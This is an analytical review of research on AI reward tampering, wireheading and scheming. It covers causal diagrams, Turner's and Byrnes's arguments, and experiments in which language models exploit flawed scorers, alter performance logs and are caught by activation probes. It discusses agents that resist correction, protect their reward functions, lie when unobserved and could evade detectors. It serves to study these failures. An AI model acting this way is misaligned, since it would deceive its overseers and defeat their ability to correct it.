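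The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box. It wrote the program that the box runs, so the output can't teach it anything about the world beyond the box, and using the box would block observations that could.

The prediction-seeking agent's reward depends on the accuracy of its predictions, and the knowledge-seeking agent's reward depends on what it knows. Both rewards depend on internal states, but the two agents behave in opposite ways, so this dependence alone doesn't determine whether an agent will deceive itself. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by arguments, not as rigorous theorems. They also assume that the environment is a program with a definite output for each series of actions, so their results don't establish what a knowledge-seeking agent would do in front of a noisy television.

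In the second half of the paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward to 1 can gain more only by keeping it there longer. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. It can overwrite its reward while leaving its other observations alone, so it can still detect threats. An agent that has taken over its reward may therefore remain dangerous, because it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

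### Tracing the paths to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyze tampering with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows lead into a decision from the information available to the agent. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. For the robot rewarded for a belief, the paths are:

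action → room → belief → reward

action → belief → reward

The designer wants the robot to earn reward by changing the room, but the robot can also earn it by changing its belief directly. If the designer removes that direct path from the problem the robot is solving, the robot has no reason to use it, however capable it becomes. A diagram can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but it can't prove that an agent does have one, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.

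An agent can tamper with the function that calculates its reward or with the information that the function receives. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first kind of tampering with a small grid where an agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + k × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants d to be 1 and k to be −1, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also switch either setting between 1 and −1 by standing on a marked square. If the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, the possible results are:

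| How the agent plans | What it does | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets d and k to 1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and protects that function | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | −2 |
| Judges plans by its current reward function and ignores possible changes to it | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
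| Tries to learn what the user wants | Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
| Predicts what the user would have wanted if the agent had followed a safe policy | Collects the diamond | 1 |

An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive gets 3 per step after changing the settings. As a remedy, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by changing k to 1 if its current function doesn't value the result.

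This remedy can make an agent resist correction. If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behavior, it has a reason to keep the old one. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its current function, it has no reason to change that function or protect it, either from the user's corrections or from accidents. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, may take changes in later behavior into account, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may ignore them. A designer could therefore get an agent that resists correction just by choosing a particular algorithm.

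An agent can also treat the user's wishes as a fixed fact to learn about. It then has no reason to corrupt the user's feedback, because it would learn less from corrupted feedback. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and the agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

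The agent can avoid that problem by predicting what the user would have wanted if it had followed a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. However, it may then ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. Both methods also leave the agent with a reason to seek information, which it might do by interrogating the user.

All these remedies depend on assumptions about the reward function or the data from which the agent learns it. One assumption is that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Privacy may be hard to maintain for rewards that depend on internal states. If developers inspect an agent's beliefs and shut it down when they don't like what they find, the beliefs affect the world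 without any action by the agent, which gives the agent a reason to change them.

### Beliefs as a defense against tampering

A reward that depends on the agent's beliefs can also prevent tampering. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it succeeds.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on its camera image. An image of a clean room earns 10, and taping a picture of a clean room over the lens subtracts 1, so the robot can earn 9 by taping up the picture. Now suppose the reward is instead 10 times the probability that the robot assigns to the room being clean, and that the robot works out this probability from everything it has seen and done. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the room is clean before it tapes up the picture, it will still think so afterwards, because the picture looks the same whether the room is clean or dirty.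 Taping up the picture then earns 0.5 − 1, or −0.5.

The robot might still alter the part of itself that turns observations into beliefs. To remove this incentive, Everitt and colleagues have the agent judge future situations with its current model of the world and plan as if it will keep using that model. Using its current model, the robot predicts that after the alteration it will be standing in a dirty room with a false belief, so the alteration scores −1 and cleaning scores 7, the same scores as when the robot judged plans by the state of the room.

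A reward function that depends on an agent's beliefs has to decode them correctly. A model might represent a 90% chance that the room is clean as either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the first representation into the second, a fixed reward function will start to reward dirty rooms. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent further training of its model, unless its planning ignores such changes. Even with a stable model, an agent could look for beliefs that the reward function decodes incorrectly.

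The agent's beliefs must also contain the relevant information, so its observations have to show, at least sometimes, how the task is going. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a good answer for large errors, but small ones are more worrying because an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to select plans that its model overrates.

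A reward function could instead depend on the full history of the agent's observations and actions. In principle, it could reward the agent only while the agent followed a series of actions known to complete the task. But a designer who already knew that series could program the agent to carry it out.

Everitt and colleagues analyze these remedies mathematically and show that an internal-state reward can remove an incentive to tamper if the agent plans in the right way and the reward function can read the agent's beliefs. They leave it to later work to turn the remedies into practical algorithms and test them. Their analysis also doesn't help a designer choose the right reward.

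### Does training with reward make an agent want reward?

The reward-seeking agents discussed so far pursue reward because researchers defined them that way. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training a neural network with reward won't usually produce such an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, a person who is a reward optimizer would rather have the reward from eating pizza than the pizza itself.

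In Turner's explanation, reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens computations such as recognizing trash and reaching for it, and the AI comes to care about putting trash away. It might later learn that it could press the button itself to get reward. But it can predict that being rewarded for pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

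One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting trash away. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't make this their main goal.

In 2023 he limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. He also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and expects intelligent agents to have some weaker values of this kind.

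The clean-room robot shows where his argument is strong. Suppose the robot alters its belief with probability p and otherwise cleans the room, for totals of 9 and 7. With a standard policy-gradient method, the average push toward altering the belief is proportional to

2p(1 − p)

where 2 is the difference between the two totals. The push is 0.5 when p is one half, about 0.02 when p is 1%, and zero when p is zero. If p is one in a million, the robot has only about a 1% chance of altering its belief even once in 10,000 attempts. Until it does, it has no experience from which to learn that altering the belief pays.

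A language model that grades itself, as in Africa and Ting's experiments, doesn't face this obstacle. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict the effects of pressing it, but a model that grades itself controls its reward from the start. Such a model may still not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. It has learned to write high grades, but the experiments don't show that it would look for another way to get reward if it could no longer grade itself.

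In an answer to the question *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Seth Herd argues that agents able to predict outcomes and plan will pursue reward unless their designers build them very carefully. Human behavior seems to contradict this. People plan, but they also sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse to enter an "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that simulates a life full of rewarding experiences.

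Herd thinks that people do pursue reward but calculate it badly. They imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each one seems. The thought of abandoning their families is so painful that it outweighs all the pleasures the machine could offer. A more rational agent would add up its future rewards more accurately, so it would be more likely to enter the machine. Herd bases his argument on theories of how the brain makes decisions and doesn't test it on AI with an experiment.

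Herd's reply is convincing for a robot that predicts its own reward and picks the plan with the most. That robot will find that altering its belief earns a reward of 9. But another robot could plan just as far ahead and score the results with a value function it learned while cleaning rooms. If that function gives clean rooms high scores, the robot will clean. The ability to plan doesn't determine how a robot scores its plans, so Herd's argument also needs a reason why greater intelligence would make an agent switch from scoring plans by its learned values to scoring them by reward.

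### Learned values that resist reward

In *Reward function design*, Steven Byrnes gives a human example of learned values overriding reward. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would respond strongly to the drug, but only after the person had taken it. The value function evaluates the plan beforehand and assigns it a low value.

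This protection can wear off with experience. Suppose the clean-room robot values cleaning at 7 and altering its belief at −1. Each time it alters the belief by accident, it receives a reward of 9 and moves its estimate of that action's value a fifth of the way toward 9. The estimate rises to 1 after one accident and 2.6 after two. After eight it is about 7.3, and from then on the robot prefers to alter its belief.

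People sometimes take medication to make a drug less rewarding, rather than only avoiding the drug. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect. Byrnes describes this as people editing their reward function to agree with their value function. The rats, by contrast, used the electrode to increase their reward.

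The people in these examples are acting wisely, but Byrnes asks the reader to consider the same behavior from the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function. Suppose a robot has learned to value clean rooms above everything else, and its designer then adds a penalty for vacuuming at night. The robot might predict that the penalty will make it clean less, and so disable the penalty before it takes effect. Normally a bad plan leads to a low reward, which corrects the value function for next time, but if the plan is to edit the reward function, the correction comes too late.

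An agent's defense against wireheading can also make it resist correction. Turner includes a similar remark by Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want control of its reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. If Turner is right that agents come to value what accompanied reward, designers have less reason to fear agents addicted to reward and more reason to make sure an agent has learned the right values before it can protect those values.

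### Reward as evidence of value

In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed a different account of why people resist wireheading. He began with a puzzle about standard reinforcement learning, where reward is both the signal an agent learns from and the thing it tries to maximize. In people, the signal has to be simple enough to be innate, such as a response to sweet food. But if people were trying to maximize that signal, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways to get it, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers it.

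The opposite view, that reward is the achievement of a person's own goals, does not easily explain where new goals come from, because learning a goal seems to require already having something to aim at.

De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind aims at a quantity he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence of how much of it something has. He compares this with sight. Signals from the retina help a person estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Reasoning can also change an estimate of value directly, as when someone wants a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

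On this view, an agent that wireheads produces misleading evidence about its own goal. A rational agent that knew where the signal came from would discount it, as a person discounts an optical illusion. The robot that taped a picture over its camera reasoned similarly when it kept its estimate at 5%.

But this defense requires the agent to recognize that a signal is misleading. De Font-Reaulx observes that an ordinary learning rule can estimate basic value from reward signals if their errors average out to zero. If a meal has a basic value of 2 and the signal is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, the estimate settles at around 2. The rule fails if the signal is systematically wrong. In his example, basic value for an animal is healthy eating, but the signal responds to sugar. If a sugary meal is worth 2 but always produces a signal of 8, the estimate settles at 8, and eating more meals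 doesn't correct it. Tampering creates this kind of error, so an agent that uses only the ordinary learning rule can still become addicted.

An agent with a better understanding of its signals needs some prior idea of how they relate to basic value. If that idea is wrong, the agent could dismiss accurate rewards as illusions. The same difficulty affects Everitt and colleagues' agent that tries to learn what the user wants, and de Font-Reaulx compares his proposal with earlier work on such agents. Evolution may have given animals a workable idea, but an AI's designer would have to provide one some other way. The theory describes an agent that would have no motive to wirehead, but gives no method for training one.

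### Do language models represent or pursue their reward?

Current language models provide some evidence on whether training leads agents to think about reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and rewarded them using a flawed automatic scorer outside the models. They used a more complete scorer, which played no part in training, to measure how well the programs worked. The pass rate on the flawed scorer rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the more complete scorer peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%.

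At intervals during training, the researchers showed a model a program and asked it whether the program solved the task, whether the scorer would accept it, and why the scorer might accept a program that didn't work. Two other language models graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades. The models first got better at judging whether programs worked, then at predicting what the scorer would accept, and then at explaining the difference. All three improvements came before the models began to exploit the scorer often. A model that answered well but rarely exploited the scorer tended to exploit it more later.

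When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward that matched the real task, the models largely stopped exploiting the scorer but could still answer the questions. They quickly resumed exploiting it when the flawed reward was restored. Removing the corresponding patterns from the models' activations reduced exploitation while mostly preserving their programming ability.

This result is good evidence that training can teach a model to represent what its scorer rewards, and that the model uses this information. It weakens the assumption that a model trained with a policy-gradient method will ignore the source of its reward. But the order of the improvements fits Turner's expectation that an AI would learn to think about the task first and about reward later. A model could also use its knowledge of the scorer to write programs that satisfy both the scorer and the user, so the result doesn't show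 that these models value reward for its own sake.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes reward tampering as the highest of four levels of reward hacking. At the lower levels, a model exploits superficial features such as length, takes shortcuts in its reasoning, or manipulates the judge. At the highest level, it changes the tools, logs or tests that people use to assess it.

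*The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models altered external logs of their own performance during training when the prompt gave them a motive. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, behaved harmfully in 74.4% of the tests that supplied only background information, but this figure covers ten kinds of harmful act, most of which had nothing to do with scores. A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B did so in only 3.3%. The training reward came from separate tests of the models' programs, so changing the log didn't raise it, and Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish this tampering from reward hacking. It is evidence that a model may tamper with a measure of its performance for reasons other than increasing its reward, such as a threat to replace it.

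Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a plausible result of training because it is a single, simple goal that applies to every task. It also reports that some current models show signs of similar motives. But other goals could produce the same behavior during training. An AI might want high reward for the whole task, or only the reward that reinforces its present action. Or it might want developers to keep using it, and would then give up reward whenever that helped it stay in use.

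A direct test would be to offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. This is similar to Turner's choice between reward and the task. Redwood Research expects that a pure reward-seeker would in theory accept, even if the developers then decided not to use the AI. However, the AI might decline if it didn't believe the offer and expected the developers to interrupt it and train it not to do the same again.

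## The argument for rewarding thoughts as well as behavior

The flawed scorer in Beigi and colleagues' experiment graded only the finished programs, so a program that fooled the scorer scored as well as one that worked. Steven Byrnes argues that rewards of this kind, which he calls behaviorist, will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning that it acts cooperatively while looking for a chance to do something very harmful, such as seizing power. He thinks a reward that also depends on the AI's thoughts might avoid this, and his main evidence is that human brains seem to use such rewards.

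### Being honest and not getting caught

Suppose a developer wants an AI assistant to be honest and gives it a negative reward for every lie that a reviewer finds. An assistant that wants to be honest will do well, and so will one that only wants to avoid getting caught. The two behave differently only when nobody would notice a lie. A behaviorist reward depends only on what the assistant does, so it can't directly favor the honest motive.

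Byrnes next argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that some lies will go unnoticed, because an AI can learn a rule only by sometimes breaking it and no reviewer will recognize every borderline case. He doesn't expect a reward model trained on many labeled examples to solve the problem, because an AI that can fool a person can also fool a classifier, and classifiers often give strange results on inputs unlike their training data. A penalty for unfamiliar behavior might prevent this, but it would also discourage new ideas.

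The last premise is that training favors the motive that best fits the rewards. In an invented example, a reviewer finds 95% of lies. A lie earns −10 if the reviewer finds it and 1 otherwise, while honesty earns 0.

| What the assistant does | Average reward per opportunity to lie |
|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 |
| Always lies | −9.45 |
| Lies only when nobody will notice | 0.05 |

A larger penalty doesn't change the last row, because an assistant that lies only when nobody will notice never receives the penalty.

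The example assumes that the assistant knows exactly which lies the reviewer will miss. If it can only estimate the chance q that the reviewer will find a particular lie, lying pays when

(1 − q) − 10q > 0

which means that q is below 1/11, or about 9%. With a penalty of 100, q has to be below about 1%. An assistant that knows only the overall figure of 95% does best by never lying. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is good at predicting its reviewers, and a larger penalty does help against one that isn't.

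Byrnes also has a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Money, computers and influence outside the lab would help an AI with almost anything its developers reward, from winning video games to writing scientific papers. Unlike in the debate over wireheading, the AI doesn't have to want reward for its own sake, since one that sincerely wanted to write a good paper could also use the extra resources. He accepts that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning rarely finds the best possible policy in a complicated world.

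His claim is about what an AI would like to do if it were sure it could get away with it, and he leaves aside whether it would ever have the chance. He compares the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and says he would like to go to space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but to stop him from wanting to go, they would have to make sure he never enjoyed being high up.

Developers could punish the misbehavior they find, but Byrnes doubts that this would remove the desire. Suppose guards repeatedly punish a prisoner for trying to escape. If he later finds the guards gone and the front door open, he will leave, because the punishments taught him only which attempts fail. The example is a good reason not to rely on punishment to remove a desire, but it doesn't show that training would create such a desire in an AI, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished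 him.

### Which AI systems the argument covers

Byrnes is mainly concerned with "brain-like AGI", a general AI that would invent things and run complex projects using methods similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built one. He expects it to learn a model of the world, use it to imagine plans, and choose between them with a learned value function. Such an AI could think of a new way to deceive people and succeed on its first attempt.

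He extends the argument to future language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Language models are first pretrained to predict a huge amount of mostly human text, and in 2025 he thought most of their abilities still came from this stage.

This condition is important for Byrnes's reply to the objection that developers already train chatbots with behaviorist rewards and the chatbots don't aim to launch coups. He answers that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a chatbot more polite and relevant but adds little ability. Developers also limit how far this training can change the model. Without that limit, a weak learning algorithm that found an error in the reward would produce something harmless, such as the word "bean" over and over, while a powerful one would produce an agent that pursued strange goals intelligently. Chatbot training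 also does little to encourage long-term planning.

He is less reassuring about models trained on tasks where a program can check the answer. By 2025 these models had often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to weaken the good behavior models learn in pretraining. But he accepts that the obvious lies of one such model, OpenAI's o3, are not examples of the failure he predicts, because developers know how to train away misbehavior they can see. The lies still show that imperfect rewards can teach bad behavior. The absence of visible scheming is weak evidence against his prediction, since a scheming AI would behave well whenever it thought someone was watching.

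Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that training rewards what an AI does over a limited period, so an AI would learn to seek power only if doing so increased its reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people make plans that span much longer than their experience of reward, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. The reply is convincing for an AI that imagines distant outcomes and evaluates them, but Shah's point still applies to a model that mostly repeats what worked in training.

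Shah also argued that AI systems helping to oversee the training only have to be good enough that the AI being trained can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the reviewer example, this would mean that the assistant never had more than about a 91% chance of getting away with a lie. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that the AI would want to escape control, not that it would succeed. This doesn't fully answer Shah, because if the assistant can't tell which lies will work, lying lowers its average reward, and training wouldn't systematically produce a preference for secret lies.

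A different objection is that training may favor the motive "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because it is simpler. Byrnes answers that learning algorithms can already handle exceptions that affect reward. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program, could learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity would determine the AI's motive only if the AI had no evidence that breaking rules could increase its reward.

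But a reviewer's future mistakes are harder to recognize than a blue ghost, and the exception for blue ghosts holds every time. In the example, an assistant that always lies gains 9.45 per opportunity by becoming honest, and then only another 0.05 by learning the exception to honesty, so it would probably learn honesty first. Whether it then learned the exception would depend on how long training continued and how predictable the reviewer's mistakes were.

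### A spider behind the sofa

Most people pass up some chances to benefit by secretly harming others. In *Reward function design*, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, even though the aliens are so far away that their fate could never affect him, and nobody would ever know.

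A behaviorist reward would respond to the tea but not to the aliens, whose planet is too far away to affect any measurement. Byrnes says his brain's reward function also responds to his thoughts, so thinking about the aliens' suffering gives him a displeasure "every bit as real and immediate as stubbing my toe".

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem includes the cortex and acquires its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains innate drives that work roughly like a reward function. The difficulty with social instincts is that the steering subsystem has to respond to thoughts about other people, which the learning subsystem has to learn.

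*Social drives 1* uses the example of a spider to explain how this might work. Evolution can give an animal an innate detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is hiding nearby, say behind a sofa. However, the belief has a lot in common with the sight of a spider, and the brain could use this similarity in two places.

A learned value function could make someone fear a hidden spider at first, but the fear would fade if the reward function responded only to visible spiders. Suppose someone who has learned to fear visible spiders initially gives a hidden one a value of −1 as well. Believing that a spider is hidden nearby brings a reward of 0. If the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward the reward each time, it is −0.8 after one experience, −0.33 after five and −0.11 after ten. The person learns that a hidden spider is nothing to worry about, and that closing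 their eyes is a good way to deal with a visible one.

Generalization can also happen in the reward function itself. Suppose the reward function includes a learned predictor that was trained on visible spiders and also responds to similar thoughts. If the belief in a hidden spider now produces a reward of −0.6, the value function learns from that reward, and the belief's value settles at −0.6 instead of fading to 0. Byrnes calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward signal because it happens before the brain produces the reward.

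The predictor could lose this ability if it kept learning from every experience, since people often think of hidden spiders when there is no spider to see. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this problem for social instincts by pausing the learning when nobody is there. A predictor learns to recognize another person's presence while innate detectors are responding to a face, a voice or a touch, and it continues to respond to thoughts while the learning is paused. People can therefore keep caring about an absent friend without learning that it is harmless to hurt the friend while they are apart.

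### Sympathy, approval and pride

Byrnes proposes that a single brain circuit produces four kinds of social reward. Which kind a person gets depends on whether they see someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Is not thinking about the person | Sympathy reward, for the friend's happiness | Schadenfreude reward, for the enemy's suffering |
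| Is thinking about the person | Approval reward, for the friend's good opinion | Provocation reward, for picking a fight |

Sympathy reward resembles the coupled drive in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiments, where the simulated possessor of the food received a reward that depended on its partner's actual energy. Sympathy reward instead depends on how the other person seems to be doing, so a mistaken belief that a friend is suffering hurts as much as a correct one.

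People can also get approval reward from imagining approval. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes gives the example of a friend, Zoe, whose good opinion is rewarding even when she is absent and it is only imagined. In *Social drives 2*, he guesses that a typical person might imagine approval this way 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel a little pride just from wearing a pair and imagining what those friends would say.

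Rewarding thoughts as well as behavior would explain why people follow norms in private. Suppose keeping a lost wallet is worth 1 to the person who finds it, and the thought of a friend's disapproval produces a reward of −2. Keeping the wallet then brings a total of −1, even if there is no chance that the friend will find out. The finder may know the friend won't find out and still feel bad, just as someone can be afraid to sit on a box with a spider sealed inside. Byrnes says this effect biases decisions, possibly only slightly, and is more confident that it exists in the short term than in the long term.

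Pride also differs from the wish for praise in that it rewards what a person is doing and thinking now, so it doesn't directly encourage long-term schemes. Someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow, by contrast, has a reason to plan, and perhaps to deceive.

Byrnes thinks approval reward also shapes which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire reading may see a wish to read as a real goal and an urge to go for a walk as restlessness. Among friends who admire time outdoors, the same person might see the two desires the other way around. Byrnes expects people who can change themselves to strengthen the desires they identify with, which fits the earlier example of people who take medication to resist an addiction.

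### Comfortable thoughts

When thoughts produce reward, people can learn to think whatever feels best. Suppose thinking about a sick friend gives someone a reward of −3. Helping would end the distress, but the effort would give a reward of −2. Thinking about something else would end the distress with almost no effort, so the person can learn to do that and leave the friend without help. Directing attention is an internal action, so the person would be learning to control part of their cognitive architecture, as Sutton and Barto expected of agents.

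People can also stop feeling sympathy by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, unimportant or less than a person, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is approval reward. If turning away makes the person imagine how callous this would look, and that thought gives a reward of −2.5, then helping, at −2, becomes the better choice. He adds that love and anxiety can also keep someone's attention on an unpleasant subject.

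Approval reward has similar weaknesses. People may avoid friends who disapprove of them, and powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes has noticed that when someone important to him compliments one of his posts, he wants to reread it, which he calls a waste of time. The urge probably arises because he can then imagine that person enjoying each paragraph.

Neither reward guarantees good values. Approval reward can make people honest or ruthless, depending on whom they admire. Sympathy reward can extend to teddy bears, and it gives people some motivation to force an unhappy person into an experience machine. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually keeps people from acting on that motivation. The two rewards can offset each other's failures, so a designer who copied only one would lose that protection.

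### Does the argument also apply to rewards for thoughts?

One commenter asked whether Byrnes's argument also applies to any imperfect thought-based reward, since an AI might learn to follow the rules unless it could get past both the reviewer and the part of the reward function that examines its thoughts. Byrnes partly agreed. He accepted that the argument applies to at least some thought-based rewards, such as curiosity, and that he had not yet properly explained why it should fail for others.

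The numbers support the commenter. Suppose the developer adds a detector that recognizes 80% of intentions to lie, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. Only 1% of lies would then escape both. An assistant that could predict these cases would gain 0.01 per opportunity instead of 0.05. The incentive is smaller, but Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on its size. If a few unnoticed lies are enough to teach the wrong motive under a behaviorist reward, they should be enough with the detector too.

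Rewards for thoughts therefore need some advantage besides finding more lies. One possible advantage is that the AI could receive a negative reward for considering a lie before it told the lie and benefited from it. Another is that the AI has to think about a lie in order to tell it, even when the lie can't be detected from its behavior. But the AI might come to represent its plan to lie in a way the detector doesn't recognize, or avoid describing the plan to itself as a lie. People do something similar when they persuade themselves that a suffering friend is fine.

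The pause in learning may matter more. Byrnes worries that training will eventually fit an AI's desires too closely to the reward function, including its mistakes, which he calls over-sculpting. Stopping training earlier could leave the AI with desires that ignore some of those mistakes. The human predictor that learns only in the presence of other people would be a natural example of this. But an AI with less closely fitted desires has to extend them to new situations without correction. Byrnes has no solution to this problem, and he considers it too crude to switch off all changes to an AI's desires after a set time.

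### What the human case proves

People can learn from reward and still decline to harm others when they could do so in secret. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that every powerful learner must become ruthless, but much weaker evidence that rewards for thoughts explain this restraint. Byrnes's theory includes two groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy, and he acknowledges that, as far as he knows, they are "not yet known to science".

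There are other possible explanations for why people follow rules in private. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, follow those rules and punish people who break them. If people have a separate capacity of this kind, they might follow a rule in private without imagining anyone's approval. Upbringing and habit could also contribute.

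Byrnes suggests that many sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, which weakens sympathy and approval rewards but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. If he is right, people with weak social rewards behave more like the AI in his argument. But this is a conjecture, and sociopaths may also differ from other people in many ways that affect their behavior.

Even if the theory is right about people, it might not carry over to AI. An AI with sympathy reward could care about other AIs and be indifferent to humans. Human drives also vary in strength, and Byrnes thinks nearly all of them cause serious psychological problems at either extreme. He expects that designers will need trial and error to find the right strengths, which is dangerous if some settings produce an AI that hides its motives.

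### An experiment that could test the argument

Another commenter suggested studying an AI that sometimes has access to information it isn't supposed to use, such as a coding model that can see the tests for its program. Researchers could train identical copies of such a model with three rewards:

- The first copy receives a penalty for cheating that is visible in its program. The penalty misses 5% of cases, which follow a pattern the model can learn.
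- The second receives the same penalty, but it misses a random 5%.
- The third receives a penalty based on activations that indicate an intention to cheat. This also misses 5% of cases.

The error rates have to match, since otherwise the thought-based reward might work better just because it caught more cheating. The researchers would then give all three copies new tasks on which cheating left no visible sign in the program, and measure how often each copy cheated by checking hidden records of the files it had used.

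If Byrnes is right about how the wrong motive develops, the copy with predictable gaps should cheat often on the new tasks, and more often than the copy with random gaps. If he is right about the remedy, the copy with the thought-based reward should cheat less than the copy with predictable gaps, and keep doing so as training continues. If its advantage disappears with more training, that would support the objection that an AI can learn to exploit any imperfect reward. A small model that kept following the rules would not refute Byrnes, since he is mainly concerned with AI that can plan much better.

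## Experiments with rewards read from a model's activations

Several groups have trained language models with rewards or penalties read from activations. None of their experiments compared an activation-based penalty with a penalty for visible cheating while matching the two penalties' errors, so they can't settle Byrnes's argument. They show that an activation-based penalty can stop a model from cheating, and that the effect can carry over to a task the model never trained on.

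### From activations to a score

To penalize cheating based on a model's activations, a developer first needs a way to recognize it in them. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a direction in the activations that represents taking illegitimate shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, similar in length and structure, with only one sentence in each pair describing someone taking the shortcut. In one pair, a worker whose score depends on closing support tickets plans either to close them without fixing anything or to fix the underlying problem. None of the sentences involved programming.

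They ran 60 of the pairs through a model and recorded its activations at the last token of each sentence. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the honest sentence from those for the shortcut sentence. The direction is the average of these differences. To score a new text, a program multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results.

Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 2) for shortcut sentences and (1, 1) for honest ones, the direction is the difference between them, (2, 1). A text with activations (2, 3) then scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The average shortcut sentence scores 8 and the average honest one scores 3, so this text looks more like a shortcut.

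The shortcut sentence scored higher in each of the other 20 pairs, but this was an easy test because the two sentences differed in little else. In a harder test, Wu and Tang compared cheating programs with honest ones, and the cheating program had the higher shortcut score about 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance.

A developer can also train a probe, which learns the weights that best separate labeled examples. With either method, the developer has to choose which part of a response to score. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) found in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* that signs of reward hacking were strongest early in a Llama model's reasoning but late in a Qwen model's. Averaging over the whole response can hide a brief event, since one token scoring 10 among 999 scoring 0 gives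 an average of 0.01.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. The reward was 0.5 if a program compiled, plus another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, although the prompt didn't encourage this.

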